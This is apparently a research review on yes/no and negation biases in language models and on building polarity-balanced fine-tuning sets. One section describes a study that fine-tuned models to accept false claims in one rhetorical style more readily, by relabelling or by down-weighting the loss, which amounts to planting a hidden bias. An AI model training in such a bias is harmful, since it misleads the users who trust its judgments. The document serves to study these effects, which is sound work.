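### Training on the flipped arguments

Niven and Kao also trained BERT on flipped data and reported in a footnote that it scored above chance, but they attributed this to cues that involve the claim and the warrant together.

In the Google example, a model could use such a cue by choosing the warrant that contains "not" when the claim does, and the other warrant when it doesn't. This rule gives the right answer in both columns of the table without using the meaning of "monopoly". Flipping the claim can't expose the rule, because the model's choice changes whenever the claim does. According to Niven and Kao, training on unflipped data and testing on flipped data avoided the problem because the joint cues were then distributed differently in the two sets.

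The footnote gives no score and no list of the joint cues. Both the paper and the repository refer readers to a forthcoming paper for the details, but it does not seem to have appeared. Without those details, readers cannot judge how much of the above-chance score came from joint cues and how much from reading the argument.

When Habernal and colleagues introduced the task, they had already tried doubling the training data by adding an instance with the opposite claim for each item. Their networks then did no better than guessing. They suspected that the opposing claims, which often differ only by a negation, were too similar for the networks to tell apart. The drop was small in absolute terms, since their best network had scored only 56% on the test set without the added instances. Performance did improve when they instead repeated each item with the two warrants in reverse order, which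 is option-order balancing.

None of these attempts clearly showed that flipped training data taught a model to reason about the claim in the argument task, whereas balanced VQA data did make models use the picture more. Dataset size may partly explain the difference. The argument task had only 1,210 training items before doubling, while the balanced clipart set had about 22,000 and the balanced photograph set had more than 443,000. The small networks of 2018 may also have been too weak to learn what a negated claim implies from so few examples.

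### Later models on the argument task

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested nine models that had not been fine-tuned on the task and so could not have learned its cues from the training items. They combined the reason and claim with each candidate warrant to form a sentence, and took the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 54% on the original items and 60% on the flipped test set. The other eight scored between 50% and 57% on the flipped set.

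RoBERTa-large scored ten points above 50% on the flipped set. It must have gained those points from how well the warrant fits the claim, either by understanding some of the argument or by using a joint cue. Zhou and colleagues also made small edits to items from several commonsense tests. Some of these edits changed the correct answer, but the models tended to give the same answer before and after the edit.

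More recent models do far better on the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gave models the task as a written instruction, again without fine-tuning. The open model Llama-3.3-70B reached a macro F1 of 0.865 with no examples in the prompt and 0.908 with four worked examples. Macro F1 averages performance over the two answers and is close to accuracy when the two labels are equally common.

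Those scores are well above the 71% that BERT got from the warrants alone, and a model can't learn from four examples that the warrant with "not" is right 61% of the time. The simplest explanation is that these models can follow many of the arguments. But *ArgBench* uses the original items, which have been public since 2018, so some models may have seen them with their answers during pretraining. A model that had memorised which warrant goes with each reason would do well on the original items but choose the wrong warrant on their flipped copies.

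## How do current models answer when a question is turned round?

Newer models can follow many of the arguments that BERT could not, but they still contradict themselves when someone asks the same question the other way round. This matters for fine-tuning because a model that already tends to answer "no" needs very little training on mostly "no" labels before it answers "no" every time. This is an inference from how training works, since the studies below mostly tested models as their developers released them.

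*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured these habits in the most detail. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, for a total of 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. The dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang checked whether each model's answers were consistent. For example, a model that says "yes" to "Do you approve of this?" should say "no" to "Do you oppose this?"

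Huang also measured each model's opinion without relying on yes/no answers, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The rating question had 24 versions, which varied the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". A model's stance, which can range from −1 to +1, is its average rating of the greater-good course minus its average rating of the other course.

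### Four causes of the same "yes"

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of this? Answer only with yes or no." There are four possible causes.

| Cause | What the model favours |
|---|---|
| Stance | The action itself |
| Position | The option printed first |
| Word | The word "yes" |
| Verdict | An affirmative answer, whatever word or letter stands for it |

Huang separated a model's stance from its bias towards "yes" or "no" in three steps, beginning with a flip from "approve" to "oppose". Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model sides with the greater-good action when asked "Do you approve?", where "yes" favours the action, and *p*₋ the probability when asked "Do you oppose?", where "no" favours it. The stance is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and the bias is *p*₊ − *p*₋. A model that firmly favours the action has *p*₊ = *p*₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its bias is 0. A model that always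 says "yes" has *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0, so its stance is 0 and its bias is +1. If it always says "no", its bias is −1.

Asking the reversed question as well separates a model's stance from a bias toward one answer, but it can't show where the bias comes from. When the question offers "yes or no", a bias toward "yes" could come from its position as the first option, the word itself or its affirmative meaning.

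The second step repeats both questions with "no" printed before "yes". This reverses the sign of any bias towards the first option, but not of any bias towards the word "yes". Half the difference between the two measured biases is therefore the position effect, and half their sum is the word effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time. Huang's figures imply a bias of −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the difference is −0.21, a lean towards the option printed last, and half the sum is −0.70, a lean towards "no".

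The word effect still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict. In the third step, Huang asked the models to answer "A" or "B" instead of yes or no, and varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the printed order, making eight versions of each question. Across the eight versions, the model's stance and any preference for a letter or position cancel out. A consistent model gives the affirmative answer in half of them. Huang calls any excess over half "verdict attachment".

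| Model, reasoning off | Bias in the simple flip | Position | Word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Measured by the simple flip, Sonnet 4.5 is the worst model in the study and Luna is one of the best. But with the letters, Luna gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, so it often agreed both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are less reliable than the others because many of its replies were not in a readable format, and Huang could use only 43% of the planned sets with yes/no questions and 46% of those with letters.

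Luna's two results can both be right because the word effect in a yes/no question combines a bias about the verdict with a bias about the word. A bias towards affirmative verdicts and an equal bias away from the word "yes" would cancel out, and replacing the words with letters would remove only the second. Huang's data can't confirm that this happens in Luna, since a yes/no question never separates the two biases. Alternatively, answering in code may create the verdict bias. That bias isn't specific to the letters A and B, since it appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang tried, at all three reasoning settings, and ranged from +0.16 to +0.42.

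Verdict attachment depends on how the question is flipped. In a supplementary experiment, Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two full questions, one about each course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The original result therefore reflects how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" rather than a general tendency to say yes. "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" also differ by one word, so they may be closer to the approve/oppose version, but Huang didn't test them.

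### Bias near the tipping point

Every combination of model and reasoning setting showed at least one of these biases, although the number fell to 20 of the 23 after a correction for the number of comparisons. The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model's ratings showed it was nearly undecided. On dilemmas where it had a strong opinion, it usually gave matching answers to both questions. A test made up of easy questions can therefore make a biased model look consistent. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias on average, but it was nearly undecided on only three of the dilemmas. Huang's statistical model suggests that Gemini has two sizeable biases that work against each other, one towards "no" and one towards the first option.

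Reasoning reduced some of the biases. When Sonnet 4.5 could think before answering, its bias in the simple flip moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.22 at high effort, but the simple flip alone would not have shown this improvement, because Luna's bias there stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting.

The models' underlying judgments seem fairly stable. Huang had them answer in free text and used two other models to classify the replies. Both classified 97.5% of the replies as a clear choice, and these choices correlated closely with the acceptability ratings (median 0.87).

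### The lean towards "no"

Factual questions, unlike moral dilemmas, have right answers. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) studied such questions in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* and linked the lean towards "no" to missing knowledge. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on seven datasets. They first sorted the questions by whether each model had learned the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. For datasets of yes/no questions, they did this by offering a statement, its negation and "I don't know" in three different orders, so that a preference for the word "no" or for a position would not distort the sorting.

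They then asked each question in two formats, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other offering two options that meant the same thing without using those words. For each format, they measured how much more accurate the models were when "no" was correct than when "yes" was correct. If a model were simply sceptical, this gap would be the same in both formats. When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the gap was larger in the yes/no format in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The lean towards "no" was weaker when the models had an answer, even a wrong one.

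This suggests that "no" partly stands in for "I don't know". Consistent with this, the lean toward "no" shrank when the researchers supplied a text with the relevant information, and it usually shrank when they allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B lacked the knowledge to answer and whose correct answer was "yes", "unanswerable" replaced 79% of its "no" answers but only 43% of its "yes" answers. However, "unanswerable" also replaced 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct "no" answers on questions where the model did have the knowledge.

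Song and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step usually made their lean toward one answer worse, whereas reasoning made the Claude models Huang tested more consistent. The results may differ because Song and colleagues prompted 2024 models to write out their reasoning, while Huang used newer models with a built-in reasoning mode.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also reported a lean towards "no", but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Braun gave five models legal texts and asked about each in several ways, such as "valid or void?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models said "no" to the "agree" question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral one, and four of the five did the same for the "disagree" question. Braun concluded that the models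 favour the word "no" whatever it means. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

In the "disagree" question, "no" corresponds to the first option, the opposite of what it means in the "agree" question. When "no" is read that way, all five models said it less often than their neutral answers implied. The "agree" and "disagree" questions also form a framing pair, so a consistent model would say "yes" to exactly half of them. Braun's published counts give a "yes" share of 60% to 65% for the four open models and 49% for GPT-4o, which shows no lean towards "no". All five models did reject the named option more often than in the neutral question. This could be a real reluctance to endorse a suggestion, or a position effect, because the neutral question always listed that option first.

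### The lean towards "yes"

The *FramingQA* benchmark gives clearer evidence that models tend to answer "yes". Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used it to test nine open models on legal problems, personal finance posts and medical cases. An expert first decided the correct category for each text. One post is about suing a shop that has closed, and its correct category is "courts". The questions about it include these four.

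| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes |

Other versions add a detail from the text that seems to support the suggested category. The full set has 37,294 yes/no questions about 594 texts. The models answered only 52% to 61% of them correctly, whereas always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

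The researchers also calculated strict scores, which count a text only if the model answers a whole set of questions about it correctly. The models scored 1% to 8% when the set contained all the questions about the correct category and one wrong category, and they all scored zero when it contained every question about the text. These scores are much stricter than pair accuracy because the smaller set has at least 30 questions and the full set at least 54. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly, with its errors spread at random, would pass the full set only 0.3% of the time.

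Response bias is easier to see when the strict score is split by correct answer. Mistral 7B answered every "yes" question correctly for 31% of the texts and every "no" question correctly for none. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 19% and 0.3%. Seven of the nine models did better on the "yes" questions, and the other two, from Microsoft's Phi family, scored close to zero on both types of question. Some of the errors may come from the wording, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can also mean "no, it isn't one".

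Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the format and the task must matter. The lean towards "no" that they found was strongest when a model had neither the relevant knowledge nor a text to consult. *FramingQA* always supplies the text, and many of its questions end in "correct?" or "right?", which invites agreement. The model matters too, since Huang found that, on the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no" and its successor, Sonnet 5, leaned towards "yes". A developer therefore has to measure which way a model leans, using the question format that the training data will use.

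### Ignoring the "not"

A model can also fail a negative question by ignoring its polarity, as the content-only rule does. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) compared each model's answers to both questions in a pair to separate this from a lack of knowledge. They gave four models a passage and asked, for example, whether Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival, and then whether someone other than Hendrix did. Their "negation blindness" score is the share of all pairs in which the model answers the positive question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one.

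| Model | Positive questions right | Negated questions right | Negation blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 57% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 66% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 47% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku got 53% of the negated questions wrong, though it had answered the positive version of nearly all of them correctly. Missing knowledge therefore explains very few of its errors. It explains more of GPT-3.5's errors, since that model got 43% of the negated questions wrong but had a blindness score of 31%.

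Every proposition in these yes/no questions is true, so a model that says "yes" to both questions could be ignoring the negation or just saying "yes" to everything. The multiple-choice version avoids this ambiguity by asking who did *not* set fire to his guitar and offering four names. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still chose the same name for both questions in about two thirds of the pairs. Larger Llama models did better, and training Qwen2.5-7B to reason at length cut its blindness score on open questions from 47% to 17%.

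Newer models still make this error. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be correct. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the negation. The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. A preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain these errors, because neither word is a possible answer. The questions are unusual, though, and a model may sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake.

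The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Kim, Koo and Lim also found more negation blindness on questions about famous people and things. The lean towards "no", by contrast, is strongest when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Framing pairs about well-known facts would therefore be good at catching a model that ignores negation, but could miss one that answers "no" whenever it is unsure.

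### Why 50% accuracy isn't guessing

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined the internal workings of models to find the cause. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores each model assigned to a right and a wrong next word. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without the negation and 45% to 58% with it. Three findings suggest that the models were systematically biased towards the wrong word rather than guessing, even though their accuracy with the negation was close to chance.

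Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but such a shift can be too small to change the answer. For example, if a model scores "frog" four points above "dog" without the "not" and one point above it with the "not", its answer is still "frog".

The second comes from copies of the model OLMo 2 saved at different stages of its initial training. Its accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept its accuracy near 50% throughout. OLMo 2 seems to have first learned which words go together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", and only later how "not" changes the answer.

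The researchers then switched off attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to the current one, in the models' later layers. This raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, so those layers had been pushing the models towards the wrong word. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

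The two teams that looked inside models disagree about how models handle negation when they get it right. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers mostly build a representation of the opposite, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and only weakly suppress the original idea. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. The difference may come from the tasks, since "gas" has an obvious opposite, unlike "Madrid".

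Both teams attribute the failures to models still favouring their original answer too strongly. Yoon and colleagues reduced the failures with a training method that requires a larger shift the more confident the model is in its original answer. If this carries over to yes/no questions, framing pairs would only need to teach a model to give "not" more weight, rather than teach it what the word means.

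## How is a polarity-balanced fine-tuning set built and checked?

Framing pairs can teach a model what "not" does to an answer only if the correct answer really reverses between the two questions. A script that flips every label guarantees that the labels are opposite, but some of them may then be wrong. Most of the work in building a set goes into preventing that. A developer can follow these steps:

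1. Collect propositions whose truth is known, half of them true and half false.
2. Write a positive and a negative question about each proposition.
3. Label the positive question, flip the label for the negative one, and have someone answer the negative question separately to confirm the flip.
4. Vary the option order and the answer wording so that every combination is equally common in both framings, for true and for false propositions.
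5. Spread the questions over several templates, and reserve a few templates for testing.
6. Put both questions of a pair in the training set or both in the test set.
7. Audit the data before training and the model afterwards.

### Finding true and false propositions

Collections of facts often contain only true ones, so the developer has to make the false half. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) started from 1,208 facts, each with a subject, a relation and an attribute, and replaced each attribute with one from another fact with the same relation. "The capital of France is Paris" could become "The capital of France is Madrid". Both sentences name a city, so the type of word doesn't reveal which is false. But the method rules out only the attribute recorded for that fact, so the new statement can also be true if, for example, a person speaks two languages and one is swapped for the other.

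If the questions are about a document, the developer can generate the document and compute the answer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* generated its support tickets from templates with six controlled attributes and calculated each correct answer from those attributes. This avoids annotator errors and makes it easy to balance the answers exactly, though the text is less natural.

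Balancing compound statements requires a different mix of true and false facts. If half of the single facts are true and the developer joins them at random with "and", only a quarter of the resulting statements are true. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes a set of "both ... and" statements in which half are true and the truth of one part is statistically independent of the truth of the other. If both parts are equally likely to be true, each must be true about 71% of the time.

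People can also write both halves of a pair. For *COM2SENSE*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021) had online workers write about 4,000 pairs of everyday statements that differ in a few words and have opposite truth values. In one pair, the true statement is that you should turn on the lights to read books at night, and the false one is that you should turn them on to see stars at night. Workers earned a bonus for statements that fooled a model, and three annotators checked each statement. The researchers discarded pairs in which neither statement had fooled the model.

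These pairs balance true and false statements within each topic. They aren't framing pairs, because the question ("true or false?") stays the same while the proposition changes, so a developer would still have to ask about each statement in both framings. They are a good example to follow because the researchers tested whether the pairing itself helps. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, a small language model, on 800 statements chosen in two ways.

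| Training set | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One statement from each of 800 pairs | 57% | 19% |
| Both statements from 400 pairs | 64% | 40% |

Both training sets had equal numbers of true and false statements, so label balance can't explain the difference. Although the first set covered twice as many situations, the model trained on it had a pair accuracy of only 19%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the model often gave the same verdict on two nearly identical statements. In a separate test of adding more pairs, doubling the training data raised DeBERTa's pair accuracy from 42% to 48%, and tripling it added less than one more point.

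### Writing the opposite question

There are several ways to write the negative framing, and each can fail to reverse the answer.

| Method | Example that works | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Is it false that" | Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | Is it false that the library does not open on Sundays? |
| Inserting "not" | Is it true that the library does not open on Sundays? | Is it true that all the branches do not open on Sundays? |
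| Using an antonym | Is the library closed on Sundays? | Is the soup cold? |
| Asking about the other option | Is this number even? (instead of odd) | Is this a consumer question? (instead of a courts question) |

The two negations in "Is it false that the library does not open on Sundays?" cancel out, so its correct answer is the same as for "Does the library open on Sundays?" A script that flips the label once when it finds "false" or "not" will therefore mislabel it. It is safest to start from affirmative propositions and negate each one once. Even then, a sentence that looks affirmative can contain a negation in a word such as "lacks", "fails" or "immortal".

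"All the branches do not open on Sundays" can mean that no branch opens or that only some do. If half of them open, "All the branches open on Sundays" is false, but so is the negative sentence if it means that no branch opens. The positive and negative questions then both have the answer "no". Wording the negative question as "Is it false that all the branches open on Sundays?" avoids this problem.

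The position of a negation also affects how people interpret a sentence. English speakers answer "Doesn't the library open on Sundays?" as they would answer "Does the library open on Sundays?" "You don't want to go" usually means that you want to stay, but someone with no preference between going and staying doesn't want either one. A developer who writes questions about preferences therefore needs to check how readers interpret "want to" and "don't want to" before treating them as exact opposites.

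Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't reliably flip the answer when there is a middle ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Only contradictories always flip the label. "Odd" and "even" are contradictories for whole numbers, but "hot" and "cold" are contraries, and so are "wise" and "unwise", even though "unwise" looks like a plain negation. Asking about the other option has the same problem when there is a third, since the answer to both questions is "no" for a post about neither courts nor consumer rights.

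"Should" and "should not" are also contraries, because an action can be neither required nor forbidden. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes a study that flipped models' answers to negated moral questions, so that disagreeing that someone should not do something counted as endorsing the action, although the action may be merely permissible. This made little difference to the study, since only one of 198 answers classified by people said outright that an action was merely permissible. But it would matter in a training set, because the developer supplies the label.

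Some propositions have no suitable opposite because of what they presuppose. "The library has stopped opening on Sundays" presupposes that it used to. If it never did, "yes" and "no" are both misleading answers, and starting the question with "Is it false that" doesn't help. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such sentences are false or have no truth value. A developer can avoid the problem by replacing the proposition with two simpler ones, that the library opened on Sundays last year and that it opens on Sundays this year.

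### Checking that the answer really flips

The script gives every pair one "yes" and one "no" even when a label is wrong, so counting labels can't reveal a bad flip. The developer can test a pair by looking for a situation in which both questions have the same answer. For example, lukewarm soup is neither hot nor cold, so "hot" and "cold" should be rejected as a pair. The developer can also ask someone to answer the negative question without seeing the positive one or its label, and allow "neither" as a reply. If the answer doesn't match the flipped label, the developer should discard or rewrite the pair.

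*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) compares the standard negation of a sentence with three alternatives that are useful to check for. Local negation denies only part of the sentence, a contradiction conflicts with it without being its exact opposite, and a paraphrase keeps its meaning. Only standard negation justifies flipping the label.

Models can do some of the writing and checking. *DeFrame* includes a prompt for identifying a question's polarity, rewriting the question with the opposite polarity, and identifying the polarity of the result. The rewrite has failed if the two polarities match. This check is not enough alone, because a rewrite with the opposite polarity could still be a contrary.

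Yoon and colleagues measured how often automatic negation fails. Their program used grammatical analysis to find the relation a question asks about, then inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna judged the 126,756 results and rejected 17%. Grammatical problems affected 1% of the results, while in 17% the negation did not apply to the whole original proposition (some questions failed more than one check). "Never" accounted for 84% of those scope failures, usually because it added a meaning about time. The questions were open-ended and had many correct answers once negated, so the rejection rate may differ for yes/no questions.

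The automatic judge also needs checking. On a sample of 240 questions, it agreed with the majority of three people about scope 85% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because most questions were acceptable. All three people agreed on only 77% of the questions. The word "never" caused much of the disagreement, so the simplest fix is to leave it out.

If either question in a pair fails a check, the developer should remove both. Otherwise, a check that rejects more negative questions than positive ones will unbalance the set.

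### When the label changes but the meaning doesn't

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* describes what can happen when labels change without a matching change in meaning. In that study, "framing" means a rhetorical style, such as an appeal to authority, not polarity. The researchers wanted to make a model slightly more likely to accept false claims written in one chosen style. They first relabelled the false claims in that style as "SUPPORTS", but the model then gave that answer far too often, and its overall performance fell substantially.

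Suppose there are six equally common styles and half of the claims in each are false. Relabelling the false claims in one style as "SUPPORTS" raises the share of that label from 50% to 58% overall and to 100% within that style. Always answering "SUPPORTS" is then correct for every claim in that style, a sixth of the data, and little in the training data would keep the model from giving that answer in the other styles too.

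The replacement method kept the correct labels but reduced the loss on false claims in the chosen style, usually to 30% of its normal value. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of "SUPPORTS" on those claims rose by up to 5 percentage points, while balanced accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the comparison model. With Mistral-7B, that probability fell, so the method isn't reliable across models.

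Bad framing pairs can create a similar bias on a smaller scale. If the soup is lukewarm, "Is the soup hot?" is labeled "no", and the script wrongly labels "Is the soup cold?" "yes". When the writer starts from the correct "no", every error with contraries is a wrong "yes", so these errors teach the model to say "yes" to negative questions.

### One proposition in eight versions

Suppose it is true that the library opens on Sundays. The developer can ask about this in eight ways by combining a positive or negative question with two option orders and two kinds of answer wording.

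| Question | Answer options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that the library opens on Sundays? | Yes or no | Yes |
| Is it true that the library opens on Sundays? | No or yes | Yes |
| Is it true that the library opens on Sundays? | A = yes, B = no | A |
| Is it true that the library opens on Sundays? | A = no, B = yes | B |
| Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | Yes or no | No |
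| Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | No or yes | No |
| Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | A = yes, B = no | B |
| Is it false that the library opens on Sundays? | A = no, B = yes | A |

A model that always picks the first option gets four of the eight rows right, as does one that always gives the affirmative verdict. "Yes" is correct in two of the four rows that use words, and "A" is correct in two of the four that use letters. A model that answers from the framing alone still gets all eight right, so the set also needs a false proposition, such as "the library opens on Mondays", with its own eight rows and the opposite answer in each.

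A developer can fit more propositions into a set of the same size by giving each framing pair one of the four answer formats, instead of including every proposition in all eight versions. This works as long as the formats are equally common among true and false propositions.

A model can follow the usual meanings of "yes" and "no" even when the prompt defines them differently. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) swapped the definitions of two answer options and measured whether a decision model called Laya followed the definitions. With "yes" and "no", its balanced accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, so it mostly followed the words. With "negative" and "positive", it fell only from 75% to 67%. Training on a single pair of answer words could therefore leave a model with a habit tied to those words. Using letters as the answer options helps if the developer also varies what each letter means.

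Both options should also be equally specific. In an early version of the routing test in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, one option stated a rule and the other said "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters changed the models' accuracy, which looked like a preference for a letter or position. When the researchers replaced the vague option with an explicit negation of the rule, two of the affected models no longer showed the effect, so they had apparently preferred the more specific option.

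### Templates and splits

A set that uses only "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" can teach the model those two phrases and little else about negation. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, used a hand-written program to catch models that wrongly chose an option of the form "No X". In one set of tests, the program also handled "No evidence of X" but missed "Absence of X" and "X is not present". A model trained on one template could learn an equally narrow rule.

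Some rewordings should keep the same label, so that the model doesn't learn to change its answer whenever the wording changes. CondaQA, a reading test described in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), has three kinds of edits. If the original sentence says a man went to the park but not the store, the first edit rephrases it, the second says he went to the store but not the park, and the third says he went to both. Only the first edit keeps the meaning, although the second also contains "not". A model passes only if it answers the question correctly for the original and all the edits.

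Both questions in a pair belong in the same split, as Singh and colleagues arranged for their statements. If the positive question is in the training set and the negative one is in the test set, the model may have learned the fact during training, so the test no longer measures whether it can handle new propositions. Related propositions can leak information in the same way. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* kept all versions of a claim together and also grouped claims that relied on the same Wikipedia page. In a set about libraries, every question about one library would go in the same split.

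### Auditing the set and the model

The first four checks below examine the data, and the last one examines the fine-tuned model. A classifier here is a small model trained only to predict labels.

| Check | Expected result | Result that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" labels within each framing, template and option order | About 50% | 65% in one positive template: too many of its propositions are true |
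| Classifier that sees the framing but not the proposition | About 50% | 60%: true and false propositions are uneven within the framings |
| Classifier that sees the proposition but not the framing | Exactly 50% | Any other score: some test pairs are incomplete |
| Simple classifier that predicts whether a proposition is true from its words | About 50% | 70%: true and false propositions differ in style or vocabulary |
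| Pair accuracy on unseen templates | Close to pair accuracy on familiar templates | A large drop: the model has learned particular phrases |

The developer must give the proposition-only classifier the original proposition, without the framing or any "not" that the negative framing added. The classifier then gives both questions in a pair the same answer, so it gets one right in every complete pair. If it scores well below 50%, some pairs have probably been split between training and test. The classifier learns the label of the question in the training set and repeats it for the partner in the test set, where it is wrong.

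The other scores vary by chance. With 200 independent test questions, a classifier that has learned nothing will usually score between 43% and 57%, so a result of 55% is consistent with chance. With 2,000 questions, the range narrows to about 48% to 52%.

The classifier that predicts truth should be too simple to have learned the facts, since a large language model could use them to score well. Singh and colleagues used a small network without language-model pretraining, which reached 54% accuracy and 30% pair accuracy. They took this as evidence that their statements contained few artefacts, but the evidence is weak because the network had only 804 training pairs from which to learn any cues. BERT's accuracy was slightly lower, at 52%, but its pair accuracy was only 13%, so it mostly gave both statements in a pair the same label.

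If the task involves a document, the developer can also blank out the document and see whether the model's answers change. On a balanced set, a model that reads the document should give the same answer as it does with a blank one only about half the time. In one condition of the routing test in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched every time, and its accuracy was 50% because it gave the same answer to everything.

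Repeating the answer counts during training is also useful, because a model's answers can drift while its accuracy barely changes. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports this for Llama-3.1-8B under ordinary fine-tuning with correct labels.

| Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Share of "SUPPORTS" answers | False claims correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
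| None | 55% | 62% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 57% | 76% | 33% |
| 200,000 | 56% | 86% | 21% |

The published scores imply that about 59% of the test claims were true, so answering "SUPPORTS" 86% of the time is far too often. Mistral-7B moved the other way, with its share of "SUPPORTS" answers falling from 88% at 10,000 examples to 53% at 200,000. A developer who looked only at balanced accuracy would have missed most of both changes.

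## What do models learn from the negative half of the data?

Even if a data set passes all of these checks, the model may not learn to answer both framings correctly. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of "negative example" that are easy to confuse. The first is a positively framed question about a false proposition, such as "Is there a dog in the picture?" when there is no dog. Adding such questions improves truth balance. The second is a statement that contains a negation, such as "Dogs are never fish". Adding such statements changes the mix of polarities. Most experiments that vary the share of negative examples use the first kind.

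### Learning to say "no"

In 2023, models that take pictures as input often said "yes" when asked about an object that wasn't there. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, blamed the training data, because developers had fine-tuned most of these models only on instructions that fitted the picture. Their data set, LRV-Instruction, has over 400,000 instructions with answers, which GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of pictures. The negative instructions mention an absent object, give a real object the wrong attribute, or get a fact such as a name or a date wrong. The answers are somewhat noisy, since expert annotators accepted 85% of a sample of 500.

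Fine-tuning on this mixture raised the accuracy of one model, mPLUG-Owl, on the negative questions in the *MME* benchmark from 55% to 78%. Its accuracy on the positive questions also rose, from 62% to 69%, whereas it would have fallen if the model had only become more likely to answer "no".

The researchers then varied the ratio of positive to negative examples. A model trained only on positive examples got under 10% of the negative test questions right, and a model trained only on negative ones got 10% of the positive questions right, so each had learned something close to a constant answer. Between these extremes, accuracy on the positive questions fell slowly as the share of negative examples grew, from 95% with two positive examples for each negative one to 92% with an even split and 87% with two negative examples for each positive one. Liu and colleagues judged the even split best overall.

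*RSHallu* (2026), a study of models for satellite and aerial pictures, repeated this test with a fixed number of training examples. An even split did best, though the researchers had suspected it would be wrong for a field where few real questions are misleading. The ratio made little difference, which fits the loss calculation for framing pairs, where a split slightly off 50% gives a shortcut almost no advantage.

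Training on LRV-Instruction improved mPLUG-Owl less when the test asked about absent objects that would be plausible in the picture. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, the model's score rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, as a fork does with a plate.

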